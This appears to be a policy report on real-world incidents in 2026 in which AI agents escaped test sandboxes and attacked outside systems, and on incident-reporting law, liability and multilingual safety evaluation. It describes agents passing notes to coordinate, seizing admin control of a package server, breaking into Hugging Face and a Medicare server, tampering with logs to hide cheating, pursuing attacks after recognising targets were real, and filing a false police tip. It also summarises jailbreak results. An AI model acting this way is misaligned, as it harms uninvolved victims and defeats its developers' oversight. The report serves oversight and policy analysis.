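Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

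The agent was for OpenAI's internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

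OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

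The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least 29 more to report it, and officials took another nine to pass the report on. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second of these delays. OpenAI could have discovered the break-in sooner by monitoring its agents better, and the Australian government could have passed the report on sooner by giving AI companies a contact who was expecting such messages.

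Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken too long. He described the break-in in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, adds that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

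Services Australia could examine its own server, but OpenAI had the records that would show what else the agent had tried. The company offered to brief the agency and provide supporting evidence, but the government had no independent way to search OpenAI's other runs for attacks on Australian systems. The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

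### Hugging Face

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find software flaws and build attacks that exploit them. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. The agents could get software packages only through an internal server.

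In May, agents in other training runs started leaving notes for one another on that server. By 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and staff who investigated found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

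Agents got onto the internet again the next day. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used stolen credentials and new software flaws to break into its systems. They downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a METR review cited by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

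Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and published a first account (2026) the next day. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. It is unclear when that contact began.

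ExploitGym tested hacking ability, which the agents plainly had. OpenAI had underestimated how far they would go to get an answer and how well they could work together. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, but it also means that a test of the finished product reveals little about the same model when it is used inside the company. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, so a government that tested only models headed for release would have missed it.

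METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Mission Local reports that their review covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first signs dated from May. The two groups also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had responded, which are the questions a regulator would most want answered. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, which might get further because he has legal powers that METR lacks.

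### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Within two days it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that provided the test environment.

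In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

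Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. The open connection supports that view, as does the fact that the test called for attacks. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and this never led it to stop the attack. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment.

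Anthropic found the three cases on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Its account did not mention telling any government. The company had believed its search was complete, but it had missed a batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, it found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

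In late September Anthropic discovered more incidents, some involving government systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

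On 18 July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The company had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything. But it had not ruled out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of the killer. Police software or staff flagged the tip as spam, so it wasted little of the detectives' time. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

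Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on sale to the public. Sending the tip required no hacking skill, so a test for dangerous hacking ability would not have predicted the problem. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company identified it | When it told a government |
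|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unclear |
| Anthropic: the first three cases | From April | 24 July | Unclear |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | Late September | By 9 October |

### What California's law requires

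California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a law firm's guide, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold President Biden used in 2023. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" developers of such models, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

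A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. An analysis by the California Assembly points out that the law sets no standards for the content. However, a company is legally bound by its own description of what it does about catastrophic risk.

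SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which most testing arrangements miss. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services through its confidential channel, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If OpenAI had assessed its research prototype in this way in May or June and recognised the danger, officials might have learned of it before the attack.

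Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain what happened and why it qualifies, and state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. DWT (2025), another law firm, notes that the office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

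The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, with four categories. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody is injured or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The last category is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

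At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is more arguable. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide cheating, and that their written reasoning was explicit about the deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a court could find that the exclusion doesn't apply. The court would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the state has so far taken the narrower view.

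The law prohibits retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the protection. The final version mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it excludes contractors. A network engineer who noticed agents passing notes might therefore have less protection than a safety team member who heard about it later.

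The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Has anyone checked compliance?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies then verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

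SB 53's first year supports ARI's objection. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could make this accusation because the law requires companies to publish their promises. People outside government cannot check incident reports or summaries of internal risk in the same way, because these are exempt from California's public records law.

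From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the public a summary of the incidents reported to it, according to CalMatters (2025). Even the copies of individual reports sent to legislators may omit details that a company considers trade secrets. There are good reasons to hide an unrepaired software flaw, but they do not justify hiding how many reports the state received or how long companies took to file them.

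The 2026 incidents changed some minds. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would also have covered the Hugging Face attack. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, which a report after the event could not have done.

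### New York and the question of federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers less time, requiring them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents.

Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, including the duty to publish safety frameworks. New York's law goes further by creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, and by allowing penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three.

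If the Medicare break-in had counted as an incident under these laws, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August in California and by 15 August in New York, even if it had discovered the breach on the latest possible date. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. New York's shorter deadline would not help with events that fall outside the definition of an incident. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found in September that the state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face.

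No federal statute has overridden the state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Axios reported in September that Congress had passed no law on reporting AI incidents. The Carnegie report still treated SB 53 as in force in November. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive.

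California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal rules on incidents in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, according to the statute text at Counsel Stack. So far, few such federal rules exist.

### The White House mandate of 9 October

The framework the White House completed in August for testing covered frontier models had no process for publicly reporting incidents. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced such a process in a statement to Axios. The force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary.

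The statement requires AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. It calls this "not optional" and warns that the government will not tolerate delay. Curi and colleagues describe it as a break with an approach that was voluntary, at least in name.

The statement is weak as a legal instrument. It cites no statute, sets no penalty, and mentions only one basis, a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading American developers. Depending on its terms, the memorandum may bind the companies that signed it, but it can hardly create duties for "all companies", as the statement claims to do.

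The text also leaves out most of what a compliance officer would need. It does not define an incident, so a company cannot tell whether it should report an agent that fills in a form without permission or only one that breaks into a server. "Immediately" could mean right after the first alert or right after an investigation ends. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June but did not link their agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July, so the two readings would put their reporting deadlines more than three weeks apart.

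The mandate may work even though the Super Intelligence Force's statement cites no statute. The government buys AI from these companies, and in June it showed with export controls that it could shut down access to Anthropic's models within hours, so a company would be unwise to ignore the force. But this pressure works best on companies whose incidents the government already knows about, and it gives officials no right to search a company's records for other incidents.

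### Would protection from liability bring more reports?

In November the task force added guidance on limiting the liability of companies that report incidents. The aim is to reduce the legal risk of reporting. A company that reports a break-in gives the victims grounds to sue and regulators grounds to investigate, and it may avoid both lawsuits and investigations by staying silent if nobody else finds out.

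A company has a financial incentive to conceal an incident unless the fine for concealment is high enough. Suppose an incident will cost the company *L* in compensation and penalties if it comes to light. If the company keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that somebody discovers the incident and the company has to pay *L* plus a fine *F* for concealment. On cost alone, reporting is cheaper on average only if *L* < *q*(*L* + *F*), or *F* > *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to be more than nine times the cost of the incident. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would then make reporting cheaper only for incidents costing less than about $111,000.

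The chance of discovery seems low. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email, and the Philadelphia police had taken the false tip for spam. Of the victims described here, only Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. Governments therefore depend heavily on companies being willing to search their own records and report what they find.

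The calculation leaves out reputation, employees who might reveal an incident, and the possibility that the people in charge want to do the right thing. Anthropic searched for incidents in July, when no law required it to, and published what it found within a week. That is evidence against the view that companies will stay silent without legal protection, but it is limited because any companies that kept quiet are missing from the record. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents too.

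There is a serious case against shielding companies from liability for incidents they report. The Hugging Face attack happened after OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert and the company had let the test continue. A court would have to decide whether that was negligent, but a company that could erase its liability by filing a report would have less reason to stop the next test. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked whether the models had internet access before testing them. The prospect of paying for damage is one of the few reasons for companies to accept the delay such checks cause. Full protection would also leave victims to bear the cost of experiments they had no part in.

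The law can remove much of this conflict by protecting the report without excusing the conduct. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report or use the report as evidence in court, but victims can still sue over the incident itself if they have other evidence. American aviation offers more protection. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident.

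Aviation reports are useful partly because thousands of pilots file them and NASA removes their names. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it would be easy to guess who had filed an AI report. But the conditions for avoiding a penalty matter more than anonymity, and they would transfer well to AI. A company could escape fines if it reported an incident within a few days of discovering it and handed over its records. It would lose that protection if it had ignored an earlier warning, and it would still have to compensate anyone it had harmed.

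White House guidance can provide only part of the legal protection for companies that report incidents. It can tell federal agencies to treat those companies leniently, which may be valuable since the chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps run the task force. Only Congress could take away Hugging Face's right to sue or Bonta's power to enforce California's law, and even it could not stop Australia from bringing its own case.

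## Kenya and the joint tests: governments that do not control the testing

Most governments have no institute like AISI or CAISI. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such bodies, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only African member. The members have carried out three joint tests. Kenya contributed to them, but there is no documented case of it running a model itself.

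### Who designs a test and who can run it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 sources. It also records what each of the network's ten members did in the three joint tests.

They split control over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use, how to score them and what to write up. A team that only supplies tasks or translations under someone else's rules has weaker design authority. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models. A team has it if nobody can withdraw these resources at will while the funding lasts. A foundation's grant therefore counts as the team's own, but free credits from a cloud company count only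 in part.

Combining the two gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Barcelona ultrasound study |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the evaluator has none | Uhura |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI |
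| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | EU AI Office |

In the Barcelona study, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies. Researchers in Spain designed the evaluation and did all the analysis. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images. The study needed only one consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware does not explain why the hospitals had no part in the analysis.

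Masakhane, an African research community, designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages. The team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on it through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published its results independently, but either company could have cut off its access.

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed, ran and published a study of how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end processors. Sunbird needs more money to continue the work but can do so without a technology company's permission.

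Adan and colleagues found the fourth configuration only in the joint tests. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Britain led that part of the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that the AI Office had contributed tasks, measures or scoring rules.

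This placement is debatable. Adan and colleagues count a member's "own test variations" as design work, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that each of the three institutes varied different settings, such as the tools available to the model. If the AI Office chose its own variations, it should get some credit for design. The label also describes only the AI Office's role in one exercise, not its legal powers over developers.

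Adan and colleagues' main finding is that African teams with authority over a test's design but not its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. They concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The two teams they rated highly independent, Sunbird and a South African group studying sentiment in tweets, controlled both the design and the infrastructure.

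The evidence has other limits. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so "none recorded" may mean only that nobody wrote it down. Twelve projects are too few to support a statistical conclusion. Three researchers classified every case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they disagreed. Two of the three joint tests are also among the twelve African projects because Kenya took part in them, so the joint tests are not fully independent evidence for the African pattern.

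### What Kenya did

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint test, a pilot in November 2024 that Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls a "proof-of-concept". The American institute compared a model's performance in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report documents no African role in that analysis.

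In the second test, in February 2025, Kenya's institute judged chatbots' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the section about them. It did more in the third, a test of AI agents that July. It wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents needed to attempt them. The ten tasks made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks. Some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya, and the phone company Safaricom. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced these references with Indian equivalents.

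Kenya also translated the test into Kiswahili. Each language version had 156 tasks and 132 tools. The Kenyan staff then labelled what the agents had done and helped analyse records of the hacking tests. Four of them co-authored the report.

Singapore and Britain led the joint tests, and four other members contributed substantially to the design. Singapore ran the agents on its own testing software, Moonshot, wrote the instructions for the annotators and led the analysis. Australia, France and South Korea also ran models, but there is no record that Kenya did.

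Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's role as extractive collaboration. The term fits the Barcelona study better, since Kenya put its own concerns into the test and received credit for it. Canada had a similar role. It translated, annotated and analysed Farsi, but it ran no models in any of the three exercises and contributed no new tasks. The same rule would make Canada's role extractive too, which seems the wrong word for a rich country that may have preferred to specialise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents whether either country chose its role.

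They also write that Kenya had no documented right to repeat the February test, but it may not have needed one. Singapore put the test prompts and measures in Moonshot, which is open source (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The two models in the test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are open-weight. Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model would fit on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. Kenya could therefore repeat at least the Gemma half of the test without asking anyone.

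Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a lasting mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it has its own computers. Computers for a test of this size would be fairly cheap. For a closed model, however, Kenya would need the developer's consent. None of the twelve African projects documented access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed one.

### What the tests found outside English

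The February test covered ten languages and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but on privacy they were weaker in English.

The models had the most trouble with jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English, but not both. In 98 of them, it worked in Korean.

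In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. The Kenyan annotators saw models begin to explain something illegal before refusing. In one case, a model revealed a secret word while saying it would not. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English or simply repeated the question.

The agents in the July test did worse than the chatbots. Averaged across languages, the larger of two models passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller passed 23%. An agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the agent did something harmful.

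| Language | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |

The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice between English and Kiswahili. The larger model's results in the two languages differed by ten tasks out of 156, and Seah and colleagues ran each model only once per language, so that gap could be chance. In its worst Kiswahili result, which is harder to attribute to chance, the smaller model refused none of 29 openly malicious requests involving private information.

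The evidence for a language gap is stronger for Korean. Annotators compared 239 pairs of results, each from the same task in English and Korean. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in nine. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance, though differences in translation or in the annotators' judgement could explain part of it.

The Farsi results show why testers need people who can read the transcripts. In some tasks, an attacker tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and the agents scored better at resisting these attacks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the agents often started the harmful action in Farsi but couldn't finish it, because they were worse at using their tools in that language. A government that saw only the scores might have concluded that Farsi speakers were better protected. The team expects the agents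 to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

### Automated judges failed where few people could check them

Testing in many languages produces thousands of answers, so both tests used an AI model to score them and had people check the scores. For one set of Japanese prompts in February, the human annotators found 111 unacceptable answers, 59 of which the AI judge had accepted. The judge typically missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

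In July the two automated judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. On Kiswahili tasks about private information, both judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators over the smaller model's behaviour about 53% of the time, slightly more often than a coin toss would have.

The human labels are imperfect too. In the February test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. But a government that relied on the automated scores for Kiswahili would have had little idea how its citizens' AI products behaved. Kenya's annotators exposed the problem without running a model, which supports dividing up the work. Adan and colleagues draw a different lesson, which is that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least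 control over the scoring.

Control over the scoring also matters because laws differ between countries. One prompt in the February test treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was not wrong there. Whoever writes the scoring rules for an international test has to decide which country's law applies.

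### Could a few institutes test for everyone?

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. They also want international bodies to pay for lasting institutes in Africa, with their own computers, instead of separate short projects.

The alternative is for a few well-resourced institutes to do most of the testing and share the results. Experts are scarce, and few governments could match what Britain spends on AISI. A developer with four days before a launch cannot host ten national teams, and each extra team adds to the risk of a leak. Adan also made part of the case for pooling before the network's first meeting, when *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that members concentrate on work that benefits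 from collaboration, including sharing information.

Pooling makes the most sense for dangers that are much the same everywhere. If a model can break into a company network in London, it can probably break into one in Nairobi that runs the same software. Kenya would learn little by building its own version of AISI's hardest practice network, and would do better to spend the money on repairing Kenyan systems.

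But this works only if the results reach the countries that need them. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that the British and American institutes have an interest in sharing some kinds of information with the network and withholding others. Canada's institute takes a similar view in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which advises evaluators to report their purpose, methods, exact model configuration and uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. This advice is sensible, but it means that a country receiving the results must sometimes take the most important ones on trust.

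Politics can also interrupt the sharing. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. Any country that depended on AISI's results would have had to wait too, and would have had even less influence over the decision than Britain did.

Shared results also cover only what the testers thought to test. Kenya knew which frauds to include because it knew how Kenyans pay for things. An institute in London or Washington has little reason to find out whether a model will write a convincing phishing message in Kiswahili about M-Pesa.

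A government with a small budget could therefore rely on others for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge and run its own tests of language, fraud and local law, which need fluent speakers more than large computers. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. An institute also does not have to employ every expert itself. Australia ran its part of the July test with help from outside research groups and security firms, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Kenya could work with groups such as Masakhane in the same way.

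Letting each country set its own scoring, as Adan and colleagues propose, could make results harder to compare. The network's members agreed on their first shared guidance about comparability in July 2026. But even with common scoring, the 2025 results were not fully comparable, because the same automated judges made far more errors in some languages than in others. Members could keep a shared set of tasks for comparison and let each country check the judges in its own languages before anyone relies on the judges' scores.

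## What developers should disclose, to whom, and how it can be checked

Kenya's annotators could catch an automated judge's mistakes because they could see the models' answers, but much of what a government wants to know about a closed model is in the developer's own records. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, and to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details they could not publish. The commitments did not list those details. Belfield (2025) discusses which ones companies should share, and with whom, in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

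### Three proposals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn how a company builds and deploys its models, including the design, data and computing power of training runs still in progress. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all learn about risks and harms, such as test results, accidents, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. They would also learn how the company reduces those risks. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

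Kolt and colleagues' proposal is a good starting point, but some of its choices about who should receive which information are odd. In cybersecurity, they would tell only governments about known flaws in the software a developer uses. Yet they would tell rival developers and outside experts about the results of attempts to break into the developer's systems, and about its physical and digital access controls. A thief could use any of this information, so security details should probably go to the fewest people. They also leave the public off their list of recipients, although they note that developers already publish some of the information.

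In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI systems to build successors, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal came as a government task force was shaping Washington's relationship with developers.

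Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already described a disclosure mechanism that August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which adapts the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Developers would file confidential figures every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each area of research and how often people review that work. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

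The case for such filings is that the work is changing quickly and outsiders know little about it. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned METR to study how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but redacted the most useful evidence from the published report because the details might help competitors.

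The share of computing power used autonomously by AI is easy to audit but also easy to distort. If an AI agent plans and launches a large experiment by itself, all the computing power counts as autonomous. If an employee clicks "approve" first, the company could argue that none of it does. ARI therefore wants developers to report whether supervisors have the time and information to assess what they approve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes metrics for wider effects, such as whether automation speeds up the development of dangerous abilities more than safety work.

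Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a judgement that science cannot settle. Every company would record its choice at each point and the principle behind it, and the AI Office could see which companies were consistent outliers. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning.

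This would take companies little work and reveal almost no secrets. They would probably answer with boilerplate at first, but the AI Office could compare the answers with what the companies did. For example, officials could hold OpenAI to a written limit on monitorability when it releases its next model.

All three proposals are modest compared with "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project has proposed as part of an arms-control agreement between the United States and China. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under this proposal everyone could see or run almost anything that any one AI researcher could. A government could then answer most of its questions, but every participant would also have the means to copy the most dangerous models.

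### Evidence about the model

Test results show what a developer thinks its model can do and how it tends to behave. Officials also need the methods (the prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts), because a low score can result from a poor test. They need the failed runs too. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safeguard test by luck. If the developer runs the test five times, it has a 67% chance of at least one pass to report. This can happen without intent to deceive if staff blame the settings after each failure and try again.

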